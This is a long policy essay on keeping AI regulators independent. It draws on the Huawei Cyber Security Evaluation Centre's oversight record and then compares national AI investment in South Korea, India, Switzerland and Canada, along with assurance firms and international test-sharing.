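The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010 because the British government wanted to limit the risks of Huawei equipment in the country's telephone and broadband networks. Huawei owned the centre and, as The Register (2015) noted, funded it. By 2020 it had about 40 staff, who needed the same security clearance as British intelligence officers.

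From 2014 an oversight board supervised the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre. A senior official from GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, chaired the board, and a Huawei executive was deputy chair. Other departments and telephone companies also had seats. The terms of reference, printed in the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021*, required the board to work by consensus but gave GCHQ the final decision. Every year the government paid the accountants Ernst & Young to check whether the centre could control its budget, hiring and tests without interference from Huawei's headquarters.

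The HCSEC Oversight Board's first three reports were reassuring. The Register covered the first, and the next two were *Annual Report 2016* (2016) and *Huawei cyber security evaluation centre* (2017). The *Annual Report 2018* (2018) was less reassuring, and the reports for 2019 and 2020 were no more reassuring than that one.

| Report | Verdict | What lay behind it |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Risks "sufficiently mitigated" | The report gave no details of products or threats |
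| 2016 | Risks "sufficiently mitigated" | The centre found subtler flaws, three of which needed action in live networks |
| 2017 | Risks "sufficiently mitigated" | Huawei had supplied only part of its source code and could not rebuild its products consistently |
| 2018 | "Only limited assurance" | The rebuilding problem affected several product lines, and engineers had solved it for one of four trial products |
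| 2019 | "Only limited assurance" | Huawei had made "no material progress", and the centre found further significant problems |
| 2020 | "Only limited assurance" | Huawei had made limited progress, and the board judged its repair plans inadequate |
| 2021 | "No overall improvement" in quality during 2020 | Huawei had fixed the individual flaws the centre reported, but not the way it wrote software |

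The rebuilding problem was serious because the centre's engineers read source code, while networks run a computer-translated version of it. If the translation can't be repeated, nobody can tell whether the code they inspected is the code in use.

Huawei's money did not stop the board from criticising the company. The board's members, including Huawei executives, adopted the critical reports unanimously. Huawei had good reason to tolerate them, because the government allowed its equipment in British networks only under a plan that included the centre. The company could also use the reports to its advantage. Huawei's *Media Statement Regarding the 2019 HCSEC Oversight Board Report* accepted the board's concerns, pointed to a $2 billion programme to improve its software, and quoted the board's description of British oversight as "arguably the toughest and most rigorous in the world".

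Some early evaluations of Huawei's source code must have relied on incomplete material, because when the company sent its code again in 2017, every new package contained more code than the old one. The independence audits had found no serious problems in those years. A tester who is free of interference can still reach the wrong answer if the company chooses what to send.

Criticism did not bring quick improvement either. In July 2020 British officials advised telephone companies to stop buying some Huawei products, but they did so because a change in American export rules would make the products too hard to check. American sanctions also disrupted the centre, which had to move into a new company that was not on the US sanctions list.

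### What carries over to AI

An AI regulator could copy much of this design, including the yearly independence audit and the government chair with the final say. It should also check that the model it tested is the one on sale. It could write 200 secret questions, test the model with them before release, and repeat the test on the public version a week later. If the answers differed by more than the model's normal variation, the regulator could ask the company what had changed.

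HCSEC tried to examine every relevant product at least once every two years, which would be too slow for AI. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 twelve weeks after Mythos 5, and at that pace a model could have eight successors before it was examined. A regulator with few testers should therefore spend part of its time on things that change more slowly, such as how a company protects its models from theft and how it handles incidents. Likewise, the Huawei board's most important criticisms concerned poor engineering that affected every product.

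Host countries also lack the leverage Britain had over Huawei. Huawei needed orders from telephone companies that listened to GCHQ, but a frontier AI company can sell in most countries without anyone's approval. It might therefore stop funding a laboratory that criticised it.

### Who pays

Most governments would start by paying for the regulator from the general budget. This stops companies from cutting the regulator's income, but ministers could still cut it, perhaps in a year when its findings embarrass them. A budget that parliament fixes for three or four years at a time reduces that risk.

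A levy makes the companies pay instead, usually according to their sales in the country. Britain's main financial regulators raise money this way. But there are so few frontier AI companies that a regulator could depend on one of them for much of its budget. If the regulator needed €6 million a year and one company had 60% of the market, that company would pay €3.6 million, and the regulator's staff would know that their jobs depended on the company staying in the country. The treasury should therefore collect the levy and pay the regulator a fixed sum, so that a company's departure would not immediately reduce the regulator's budget.

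If a regulator charges a fee for each test, its income rises with its workload. But a regulator that depends on fees has a reason to please the companies that submit the most models, and a company that submits models voluntarily can submit fewer to avoid the fees. Fees make sense only for tests the law requires, and the company should pay the same amount whatever the result.

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) proposes a more radical arrangement, in which the government would set the required outcomes and license private regulators, and AI companies would have to buy oversight from one of them. Competition would encourage these regulators to invent better tests, which Hadfield and Clark doubt governments can do themselves. Companies might choose the most lenient regulator, so the government would audit the regulators and could set rules to protect their integrity. Clark works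 for Anthropic, one of the companies that would be choosing a regulator.

How the government rewards these regulators matters. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses a mathematical model to compare a bounty for each unsafe company a regulator catches with a payment the regulator receives every time unless it misses something it should have found.

Some invented figures show why the bounty fails. A thorough inspection costs the regulator 1 and catches an unsafe company 60% of the time, while a careless inspection costs nothing and catches nobody. With a bounty of 3, a thorough regulator facing an unsafe company earns 0.6 × 3 − 1 = 0.8 on average. But companies can see how thorough their regulator is, and if they respond by behaving safely, the regulator loses 1 on each thorough inspection and stops doing them.

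Under the second scheme, the same regulator would earn 3 − 1 = 2 for overseeing a safe company. A careless regulator would earn nothing if the government discovered the dangers it had missed. This would be hard for a small country to do, because a government that can spot missed dangers already has much of the expertise it hoped to buy. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme needs a vigilant government regulator.

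For most host countries, a multi-year public budget is the safest way to fund the regulator, with a levy paid to the treasury once there is a law to support it.

### Who appoints and dismisses

Huawei took part in every stage of choosing HCSEC's managing director in 2015. It drafted the job description, which GCHQ approved, and the two organisations agreed on three candidates. A GCHQ official chaired the interview panel, which included a Huawei executive. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board, the winner, David Pollington of Microsoft, then travelled to Shenzhen, where Huawei ratified his appointment. Huawei owned HCSEC and could expect some say in who ran it, but an AI company should have no say in who runs a public regulator.

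Ministers can also put pressure on a regulator through appointments. In September 2026 the British Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that Leung would also be security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce. Holding both jobs could let her get urgent findings to ministers quickly, but it makes it harder for outsiders to tell the institute's judgement from the government's.

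A sensible rule would have an independent panel draw up a shortlist of candidates to head the regulator, the minister choose from it, and a parliamentary committee question the choice in public. The head would serve a single five-year term, so that nobody had to please a minister to win a second. The minister could dismiss the head only for misconduct, incapacity or persistent failure to do the job, and would have to give parliament written reasons. The drawback is that a mediocre head may stay for years in a field that changes every few months.

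This protection should cover the regulator's findings but not the country's policy. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by British members of parliament on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, argues that the government must decide which risks society accepts, because it answers to Parliament. A regulator should be free to report, for example, that a model can break into a bank's network in three attempts out of ten. Ministers should then decide whether to allow the model, and defend their decision.

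### Who may publish

The oversight board of the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre reported to the UK's National Security Adviser, who decided who received its reports, so the board did not control publication. Members also had to keep information confidential unless its owner agreed to disclosure, except in the board's own reporting. The board's criticism was still published, but a regulator whose ministers are courting an AI company can't count on its criticism being published.

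The head of an AI regulator should therefore decide what to publish. The company would have 14 days to correct errors, as in the checklist for memoranda. A minister could hold back details that would help an attacker, but only in writing and for no more than 90 days at a time. Once a model is on sale, the regulator should also list every test it has completed on that model, with the date and the company's name. Journalists could then see which tests had no report.

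If testing is voluntary, these rules may make companies less willing to cooperate. A company that fears a bad report can decline to submit its next model, and no publication rule can prevent that. The regulator could at least publish the refusal.

### Hiring people who know the companies

Good testers are scarce even before a regulator imposes any rules on them. Between April and December 2015, HCSEC received 359 applications, interviewed 29 people in person and made 12 offers. Nine accepted, but one withdrew before starting. Another 67 candidates from recruitment agencies could not meet the basic requirements for security clearance. In 2017, three people who had already started work failed their vetting and had to leave. Six people resigned in 2019, which at one point left the centre with 34 staff.

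Conflict-of-interest rules further shrink the pool of people a regulator can hire. A small country might have 60 people who could test a frontier model, 25 of whom work for AI companies or own shares in them. If one in ten would accept a government salary, a ban on hiring those 25 would cut the likely recruits from six to three or four. It is usually better to hire them and restrict what they work on.

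Pay is the next problem. A regulator might offer €90,000 for a job that pays €200,000 at an AI company. Closing half that gap for the five posts that are hardest to fill would cost €275,000 a year, less than 5% of a €6 million budget, though other civil servants may resent it. HCSEC had its own promotion scheme for specialists, which applied only while they worked there. A regulator could likewise pay the higher salary only while someone works in testing, and end it if they move to an ordinary ministry job.

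A cooling-off period stops officials from joining a company they oversaw until some time after they leave. Six months is reasonable for testers, because much of what they know about unreleased models will be out of date by then and the regulator can afford to keep paying them. Paying three leavers for six months at €90,000 a year would cost €135,000. An unpaid ban of two years would save that money but would put off applicants, because few specialists could afford to leave their field for so long. The head and deputies know more about the regulator's plans, so a year would suit them better.

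People who join the regulator from a company should recuse themselves from that company's cases for their first year. This works only if they have enough other work to do, so it suits a tester who has to avoid one of five companies but not a chair who has to avoid the company behind most of the agency's work.

In 2026, Matt Clifford, chair of the British public research agency ARIA, took a senior role at Anthropic and planned to keep both jobs. Chi Onwurah, chair of a parliamentary science committee, called this a "clear conflict of interest" in a letter to the AI minister, published as the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). She asked how the government had assessed the conflict, how it would protect commercially valuable information, and when it would consider recusal insufficient. She did not accuse Clifford of misusing anything in the letter, and ARIA funds research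 and doesn't regulate Anthropic. A regulator should still be able to answer Onwurah's questions before it makes an appointment, and should not let its chair hold a paid post at a company it oversees.

Secondments, in which one employer lends staff to another, need different rules for incoming and outgoing staff. A regulator should not borrow staff from a company it oversees, because they will expect to return there. It can borrow from universities and foreign safety institutes instead. Its own testers can learn a lot from a few months at a company, but the regulator should keep paying them and keep them off that company's cases for a year afterwards.

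Staff should declare every year any shares that they, their partners or their dependent children own. Staff should sell any direct stake in an AI company, but they can keep broad investment funds that include AI companies. Those who used to work for an AI company may still own shares or options in it that they can't yet sell. They should stay out of that company's cases until they can, even if their first year is over.

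### Free credits and other gifts

AI companies often offer public bodies free credits or cheap licences. These can do a lot of good, especially in poor countries, but they can also hide the cost of a long commitment. If a company gives 5,000 teachers a free year of a licence that normally costs $200 a year, the gift is worth $1 million, but three more years at full price would cost $3 million. The education ministry should judge the offer as a four-year purchase costing $3 million, and ask whether it would choose the same product on those terms.

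A total ban would deprive schools and hospitals of useful tools. The regulator needs stricter treatment than they do, because its staff judge the donor. A gifts-and-benefits rule could read:

1. The regulator's staff accept nothing from an AI company except refreshments at a working meeting. The regulator pays for their travel, hotels and conference fees.
2. The regulator pays the normal price for any AI it uses in its own work.
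3. Free access for a test does not count as a gift if it ends with the test and the regulator records its value. The company may not choose the tests in return.
4. Other public bodies may accept credits or unusual discounts if the finance ministry approves. They publish the value at list price within 30 days.
5. No public body gives publicity, data or favourable treatment in exchange.
6. Before accepting, the public body writes down what the service will cost when the offer ends and how it would switch to another supplier.

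A regulator that relies on computing power donated by a company may have to abandon a test partway through if the company withdraws the donation, so the regulator should keep enough money in reserve to finish any test it has begun.

### Separating the buyer, the promoter and the regulator

Officials who buy AI want a good price and a supplier that won't embarrass them, while those who attract investment want good relations with the company. These aims are legitimate, but a critical test report can undermine both.

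Investment can become mixed up with oversight even when the overseers are tough. The Huawei oversight board's 2016 report said in its opening paragraph that Huawei was on course to put £1.3 billion into the British economy, which has no bearing on whether its equipment was secure. Australia's AI Safety Institute is part of the department that is trying to attract Anthropic. Britain's AI minister, who received Onwurah's questions about safety, serves partly in a department responsible for business and trade.

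Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that AISI should not lead the introduction of AI into public services, because doing so would overstretch its technical staff. Another reason to keep testers out of that work is that an institute would find it awkward to announce that a model was unsafe after installing it in 50 hospitals.

The main objection to separation is that small governments have too few experts. If a country with nine AI specialists divides them among three ministries, none of the three may be able to test a model properly. When one ministry has to do all three jobs, it can still do several things:

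- Move purchasing decisions to the finance ministry, which already buys on behalf of others. The testers can write the technical test that bidders must pass, but they should not choose the winner.
- Keep the testers together under an official who does not report to the head of investment.
- Let that official publish findings without the minister's approval.
- Ask the auditor-general or a foreign safety institute to review any serious finding about a company with which the ministry is negotiating.

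If a ministry can adopt only one of these rules, it should give up control over publication. Conflicts of interest will remain, but the ministry will find it much harder to act on them quietly.

### A yearly review

A regulator can follow all these rules and still gradually start to favour the companies. A short review each year would help to detect this. The regulator should set the review's thresholds before it sees the first results, and decide what happens if it crosses them.

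HCSEC's experience shows why late delivery should have consequences. In 2020, six of the nine pieces of hardware that the centre had requested from Huawei arrived after the agreed deadline. The auditors had reported similar delays in previous years. The board accepted the delays because they had not harmed the centre's work, and the problem remained unresolved.

The table applies the review to a hypothetical regulator with 20 technical staff. During a pause, the government signs no new contracts or agreements with the company concerned and makes no joint announcements with it. Testing continues, because stopping it would suit a company that wanted less scrutiny.

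| Measure | Last year | This year | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence in decisions that came from AI companies | 72 of 150 items (48%) | 99 of 150 (66%) | Outside audit above 60% |
| Adverse findings published within 90 days | 7 of 8 (88%) | 4 of 9 (44%) | Outside audit below 75% |
| Median time from request to working access | 12 days | 41 days | Written warning above 30 days, pause above 60 |
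| Technical staff who left for companies they oversaw | 1 of 20 | 3 of 20 | Outside check of their recent cases at 3 or more |
| Critical services with only one usable supplier | 3 of 6 | 4 of 6 | Pause on new contracts for any service with one supplier two years running |

The rise in company evidence may have a harmless cause, such as a new law on incident reports. The auditor should review 20 of the regulator's decisions and check how often its staff verified what the companies told them.

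The share of adverse findings that are published is a more worrying figure. It is a share rather than a count because a count would fall if models became safer, and a target for the count would encourage testers to exaggerate. Even one finding withheld at a company's request should trigger an audit, whatever the share published.

Access took 41 days, so the company gets a written warning. The regulator should also record who caused the delay. When AISI lost early access to Mythos 5.1, apparently at the White House's request, pausing contracts with Anthropic would have put pressure on the wrong party. In such cases, the foreign ministry should raise the matter with the company's home government.

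Three of the 20 testers leaving in one year could be a coincidence. If each had a 5% chance of leaving for one of these companies in a normal year, three or more would leave about once in 13 years. An outside check of their recent cases would be reasonable, but an accusation would not.

The six critical services have eight suppliers between them, but four of the services have only one. If three of those four also had only one last year, the government should not sign new contracts for them with the existing supplier until it has rehearsed a switch to another, unless a contract is needed to keep a service running.

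Two results support an outside audit, and they should be enough reason to audit the whole agency. Parliament should choose and pay the auditor. In Huawei's case, the company's deputy chair had to agree to the choice, and the same firm carried out all seven audits up to 2021. The firm's instructions also excluded the question of whether the centre's governance was appropriate. An AI regulator's auditor should be free to examine this, and parliament should change the firm every few years.

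The auditor would begin with the five adverse findings that the regulator did not publish on time. Perhaps two contain details that attackers could use, and the regulator could publish summaries of those instead. If the other three all concern a company that is negotiating a data centre deal with the regulator's ministry, parliament would have good reason to take the decision to publish away from the ministry at once, even though the pattern would not prove capture.

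## Deciding what to build and pay for at home

A regulator needs testers it can hire in order to be independent, and a ministry needs an alternative before it can threaten to change supplier. Testers and alternatives both cost money, and a government that already gets good AI from abroad may not see why it should pay for more at home.

### How a foreign offer discourages local projects

Cheap foreign AI lowers what a local alternative can earn. A company that builds a chatbot for tax offices can't charge much if those offices have free credits for Claude. Open-weight models have the same effect even where the government has no agreement with a foreign company. Brookings notes that near-frontier Chinese models cost so little that they weaken the commercial case for building another general-purpose model.

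These prices may not last. In its June note on the US export order, the French AI and Digital Council pointed out that access to the best AI has been heavily subsidised, and that this will probably change once OpenAI and Anthropic go public. By then, local competitors that couldn't match the low prices may have closed.

Skilled people also leave when there is little for them to work on. According to the French council, few companies in France besides Mistral and AMI Labs let developers work at the frontier, and the country is falling further behind in keeping developers. Such losses can be hard to recognise at the time. When Google bought DeepMind, according to Chatham House, people saw the purchase as a vote of confidence in British AI.

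Officials may also treat a need as met when it isn't. If civil servants already have a good foreign model, the finance ministry may decide that AI needs no more money, although the country still has nobody who can judge whether the model is safe. This effect is hard to measure because budgets don't record the projects that officials never proposed.

### When a subsidy is worth paying

Suppose a local project costs €50 million. It would return €40 million to its investor and bring €30 million in benefits to other people in the country, for example because other employers later hire the engineers it trains. The project is worth €70 million to the country, but no investor will spend €50 million to get back €40 million. A subsidy of €10 million would let the investor break even.

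A foreign company then offers a similar product at a low price, which cuts the investor's return to €25 million and raises the required subsidy to €25 million. The subsidy is still worth paying, because other people gain €30 million. If they gained only €20 million, the subsidy would exceed the benefit, and the country should buy abroad.

Cutting home investment after a foreign deal can therefore be the right decision. With €20 million in benefits to others, the project was worth subsidising before the foreign offer but not after it.

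The answer also depends on how long the offer lasts. If there is a 50% chance that the foreign price will go back up before the local product is ready, the investor's average return is (40 + 25)/2 = €32.5 million, and the subsidy needed is €17.5 million. A benefit to others of €20 million would then justify the subsidy.

The benefit to others is the hardest number to estimate, and companies asking for money have an incentive to exaggerate it. Better bargaining power and protection against being cut off by a foreign supplier can count towards it only if the project could actually replace the foreign product.

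Officials should also ask whether the investment would happen without them. In *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half*, Sahdev (2026) applies this test to India's national programme, which spends over 40% of its money on computing. Computing gets cheaper every year without India's help, so Sahdev would spend more on data, especially in the country's many languages. Sahdev is right about the trend, but lower prices in the future won't help a university that needs processors this year.

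### What the spending figures show

A government can work with foreign AI companies and still invest more at home, as South Korea has. Its science ministry has memoranda with both OpenAI and Anthropic. On 2 December 2026, parliament approved 9.4 trillion won (about $7 billion) for the ministry's AI programmes in 2027, an increase of about 84% in one year, according to 김 (2026), in *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요"*.

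Seeing a better foreign model seems to have made South Korea's government spend more. *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026) reports that officials and companies agreed that competition had entered a completely different phase after Anthropic previewed Mythos in April. But South Korea has large technology companies that can use the money, and a country without them might have responded by buying more licences.

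| Programme | Public money | Progress by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea's science ministry, AI budget for 2027 | 9.4 trillion won in one year | Three teams left in a contest to build a national model, and a larger project due to start in 2027 |
| IndiaAI Mission | 104 billion rupees over five years from 2024 | More than 38,000 processors for rent, and support for 20 models |
| EU gigafactories (very large AI data centres) | Up to €10 billion, about half of it from Brussels | Tender opened in July 2026, with the first sites due in about mid-2028 |

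South Korea's budget is roughly $135 per person for one year. The EU's is about €22 per person over several years, and India's is around 14 rupees (less than 20 US cents) per person per year. The budgets cover different things, so these figures are only roughly comparable. But people in all three places can use most of the same American models, so access to those models can't explain such large differences.

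The EU comes closest to supporting the claim. Brookings reports that the EU's public commitment to gigafactories has fallen since February 2025, when the EU spoke of €20 billion. But Brookings blames the fall on member states competing over who hosts the computers and who pays, rather than on satisfaction with American AI.

Computing power is even more unequally distributed among countries than public spending. According to *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), in October 2025 the United States had the equivalent of 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 processors, China had 231,000, and the other six members of the G7 had 79,000 between them. Private money accounts for much of this gap. Brookings cites an estimate that private AI investment in the United States was $286 billion in 2025, and refusing every memorandum would not give another country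 investment on that scale.

The same blueprint gives more reason for hope about talent. Of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That count would include a French researcher who has spent 20 years in California, so some of the 87 may be people these countries have already lost, though they might win them back.

None of these figures isolates the effect of cooperating with a foreign company. They show that cooperation does not always reduce domestic spending, but it may in countries with weaker industries than South Korea's.

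### What South Korea got for its money

South Korea launched a contest in June 2025 to build a national model with at least 95% of the performance of the world's best. It chose five teams and by August 2026 had cut them to three: LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage. Computing for the three would cost about 120 billion won ($90 million) over six months, according to 안 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침"*.

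The government eliminated Motif Technologies, a start-up, even though its model had the highest score of the teams on Artificial Analysis's index of model capability. Motif scored 47, ahead of Upstage on 37, SK Telecom on 35 and LG on 31, as Lee (2026) reported in *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*. Experts and users awarded 60 of the 100 points in the contest, and the ministry said Motif's model had done less well on usability. That may be a good reason to drop it, because a high benchmark score doesn't guarantee a useful product, but the government had set its target in terms of performance.

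By October, officials accepted that rapid progress abroad had changed the contest's prospects. They kept the contest going but planned to put about 4.7 trillion won of public money into a separate frontier project. Of this, 3.9 trillion would buy 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin processors and 800 billion would buy training data. Companies would have to match the state's investment.

Even this project aims only to come close to China's best open models. Ryu Je-myung, the vice minister in charge, stated that goal and called catching the American companies unrealistic, according to 안 (2026), in *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진"*. South Korea can already download the Chinese models at almost no cost, so the case for the project has to rest on the people it trains, on security, and on protection in case China stops releasing its models.

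The two programmes may also compete with each other. Lee Seong-yeob, a professor at Korea University, expects companies and public bodies to choose the frontier model if it succeeds, leaving little use for the national one. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) reports that another academic, Choi Kyoung-jin, warned against paying twice for the same datasets. An industry official said the first contest had enlarged the country's pool of talent, a benefit to others like the one in the worked example.

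The government will take shares in the frontier project instead of giving grants. This would let the public share any profits, and the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, said it was also meant to prevent favouritism. An opposition lawmaker still feared that the project would hand a monopoly to a favoured group (서, 2026, *배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정"*). Shares also create a conflict of interest, because the state loses money when it fines an AI company it partly owns. The finance ministry should hold the shares, and the regulator should report to someone else.

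Someone also has to use the models. The South Korean government has set aside 250 billion won for a chatbot and AI agents that run on Korean models and are open to the whole population (서, 2026, *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*). Officials say this is enough for 10 million daily users, or 25,000 won (about $19) each. Ko Byoung-chul, a computer scientist at Keimyung University, told 김 that the state should buy services from Korean companies instead of developing public chatbots itself. Companies can cite a government contract when they seek other customers, whereas a free state chatbot may take customers from them.

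### India, Switzerland and Canada

India has spread its money more widely. By August 2026 the IndiaAI Mission had chosen 20 models to support and approved cheap computing for 237 projects, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). The mission had also produced 62 prototypes and 20 working applications.

India's projects had approval for about 9.3 million processor-hours, which all 38,000 processors running together would supply in roughly ten days. That figure may leave out the computing for the 20 models, but if it doesn't, India has bought much more capacity than its researchers have so far asked for. In October, Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) reported that the programme's suppliers would probably look for customers abroad. A government can avoid paying for idle processors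 by renting a few hundred first and adding more when there is a queue.

Sarvam, one of the best-known companies in the programme, has trained models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters. In November it announced a service that also offers other developers' open-weight models, including Chinese ones. In *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?*, Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan consider it fair to ask whether a company with state support should do this, but they mainly blame a policy that backs selected champions without building an industry around them. The government denied that Sarvam had misused its support, and the company said its commercial service ran on privately funded processors, according to Amar Ujala's *सर्वम एआई पर चीनी मॉडल का विवाद* (2026). Sarvam's decision still shows that when foreign models are cheap, a local developer may earn more by selling access to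 them than by relying on its own.

Switzerland chose a more modest goal. In September 2025, two federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a model with 70 billion parameters, and a smaller version with 8 billion. They published the weights and training code and documented the data. Apertus did not compete with frontier models, but it gave Swiss researchers experience of the whole development process and a model that outsiders can inspect. A country that mainly wants to train experts could copy this approach.

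Canada has put most of its effort into computing, and announced a C$2 billion programme in 2024. It promised up to C$240 million of this to Cohere, a Canadian company, and is also supporting public research.

### Comparing the options

The costs below come from real programmes or published estimates where they exist. The times are rough.

| Option | Cost | Time | Dependence it removes | Dependence that remains |
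|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing skill | £100 million to start Britain's AISI, or a few million a year for a small team | One to two years | Having to take a company's word about a model that is on sale | Early testing still needs the company's consent |
| Public computing | Millions to rent, billions to build | Months to rent, two years or more to build | Reliance on foreign data centres | Foreign chips |
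| Adapting open-weight models | Staff and computing, from under a million for one service | Weeks to months | The need for a supplier's continuing consent | Someone else must release the next model |
| National model | $90 million for six months of computing in South Korea's contest, $3.5 billion for its frontier project | One to three years | Reliance on foreign developers for everyday work | Foreign chips, and foreign models for the hardest work |
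| Joint frontier model | Up to $500 billion | Four years or more | Reliance on foreign developers for nearly everything | Foreign chips, and partners who might leave |

Governments should first build the skill to test AI models. A foreign company can't supply this skill, because the country needs it to judge that company. Private investors won't pay for much of it, so the state has to cover nearly the whole cost, which is small. The people who do this testing can then choose an open-weight model, adapt it to local laws and languages, and keep it ready as a fallback.

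Public computing is worth buying once these teams have work for it. A national model is much harder to justify, but it makes sense if a country has a language or an industry that foreign developers serve badly, or if it needs experts who have trained a model themselves. In either case, a small model may be enough.

### How much should a country build?

The French council thinks it is risky for Europe to leave models to others and concentrate on applications. It wants Europe to give part of its public computing to frontier research, and European buyers to prefer European products. Its main evidence is that Europe lost access to the latest cyber models in June. But a European model six to twelve months behind the leaders could not have replaced Mythos, whose value lay in finding flaws that older models missed. The council also concedes in a footnote that the most advanced models do not necessarily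 bring large productivity gains yet, which weakens the economic case for building one.

Abecassis and colleagues argue that no middle power can reach the frontier alone but that several could do so together. Training a model costs the same however many people use it, so partners can share the cost. Abecassis and colleagues project that by 2028 a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion and a leading computing cluster $20.6 billion. They suggest borrowing from the way Airbus and CERN, the European physics laboratory, are organized.

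These projections may greatly understate the cost. *The Moonshot* (Leicht 2026) estimates that a joint project would cost about $500 billion over four years. More than half would pay for some 3 million Nvidia processors and the data centres to hold them, and about $25 billion would buy out existing companies such as Mistral and Cohere. The blueprint's figures cover one training run and one cluster, while Leicht also counts years of experiments, the AI agents that would write much of the project's code, and the higher price that newcomers pay.

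Leicht admits that his figures could be "off by a lot", but they give a rough sense of scale. South Korea's 10,000 new processors would be one three-hundredth of the number he thinks necessary, although they are a newer type. Paying the whole $500 billion alone would cost the EU about 0.7% of its yearly output for four years. Rich countries can afford that, though far more easily during a war than in an ordinary budget year.

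Leicht thinks a joint model is the only complete protection if the frontier matters greatly and Washington stays unreliable. But he told Reed in a June interview that he would rather see allies contribute manufacturing, chip equipment and data centres to an American-led supply chain. He doubted that any treasury would pay for a model with no business case, and he expected Washington to resist. The project would need American chips, and at first American coding agents, so the United States could stop it early.

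His preferred plan has the same weakness, since allies in an American supply chain would still depend on American decisions. guywj makes a different objection, that a $500 billion price for independence could be used to justify doing nothing. A country can gain a lot from a €5 million testing team even if it never comes close to building frontier AI.

In *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, Liu (2026) of the University of Cambridge's Bennett School calls total self-reliance "an illusion" and wants countries to specialise and form small coalitions in which each depends on the others. This is a good argument against trying to make everything, but few governments are attempting that, and it doesn't tell a minister how much to build. Liu also gives the example of South Korea, which developed its own suppliers of chip-making chemicals after Japan restricted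 exports of them in 2019. Liu regards this as damage to a regional supply chain, but it also made South Korea harder to coerce.

Brookings wants middle powers to have "enough capacity, choice, and bargaining power" to avoid subordination. It proposes that they concentrate on robots and industrial AI for hospitals, power grids and railways, where buyers care who controls the system. It also proposes that they guarantee sales through public purchasing, which comes to about €2 trillion a year in the EU. Firm orders helped Airbus grow, whereas Gaia-X, a European cloud project, had little money and no product of its own.

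Brookings describes its goal as modest but estimates that reaching it would take several hundred billion dollars, far more than existing European programmes can provide. China is also well ahead in robotics, accounting for 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024. Even so, the Brookings approach is the easiest to adopt in part. For example, a health ministry doesn't need a coalition to require that any hospital AI it buys work with more than one model.

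### Britain's assurance industry

AI assurance firms check that AI systems work as they should. Most local AI projects lose customers when a better foreign model arrives, but assurance firms can gain customers because every hospital or bank that adopts the model may want it checked. In the worked example, the foreign offer could raise the investor's return from 40 to 55, and the project would need no subsidy.

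Britain has a head start in AI assurance. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that the industry supports 12,500 jobs and adds more than £1 billion a year to the economy. They credit AISI and the Bletchley Park summit with much of the growth around frontier AI. The government has created an £11 million fund for new assurance technology and estimates that the industry could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. That would require nearly twentyfold growth, so ministers should not plan budgets around it.

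The public support is cheap compared with building models. AISI's free Inspect software saves new firms from writing their own, and British staff who already know it have an advantage abroad. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that if AISI helps set testing standards, Britain's national accreditation body could certify the firms that meet them. Certified firms could win government work and use that work to attract private customers.

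Assurance doesn't replace AI models, and private assurance firms depend on AI companies for access to the systems they check. An American company can refuse them as easily as it can refuse AISI.

### Can paid testers stay independent?

A firm that sells tests to AI companies has the same reason to please them as a regulator funded by their fees. Pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat provide good evidence that this matters. In an experiment published in 2013 by the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, auditors chosen and paid by the factories they audited often reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. The researchers assigned other auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors reported more honestly, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

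AI test results are harder to recheck than measurements of chimney smoke, because a model may behave differently from one run to the next. But a government could copy most of the design. Developers would pay into a fund, the regulator would choose a certified firm for each test, and AISI or a similar body would repeat perhaps one test in ten. A firm whose results repeatedly looked too favourable would lose its certificate.

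A limit on the share of its income a tester can earn from one customer would also help, but this is difficult when there are so few frontier companies. If only five companies need frontier tests and each buys the same amount, a specialist firm gets 20% of its income from each. A 10% limit would put it out of business unless it found other work.

Banks, hospitals and ministries could hire firms to test the models they use. They bear the consequences of a bad model, so they have more reason than its developer to want an honest report. Large public contracts for testing would therefore help these firms grow and make them more independent of developers. Buyers can still put pressure on a testing firm, especially when a minister has already announced the new system, so the firm should send its report to the regulator and the customer at the same time.

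Testers should also say who paid for each report and whether they sell the same company anything else. A firm that helps a developer fix its safety filters should not certify those filters a few months later.

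## Sharing tests and bargaining with other countries

Few countries can afford a testing team like Britain's, so it makes sense for governments to divide the work. They can do this in three ways, each with its own requirements.

| Joint action | Example | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing test results | An institute sends a partner its findings on a model's hacking skill | Comparable methods, and company agreements that let findings cross borders |
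| Relying on another country's tests | A ministry buys a model because a foreign institute judged it safe | A competent tester that is free to report bad news, and some way to check its work |
| Bargaining as a group | Ten countries ask a company for the same early warning of dangerous abilities | A common demand, and a reason for each member not to settle alone |

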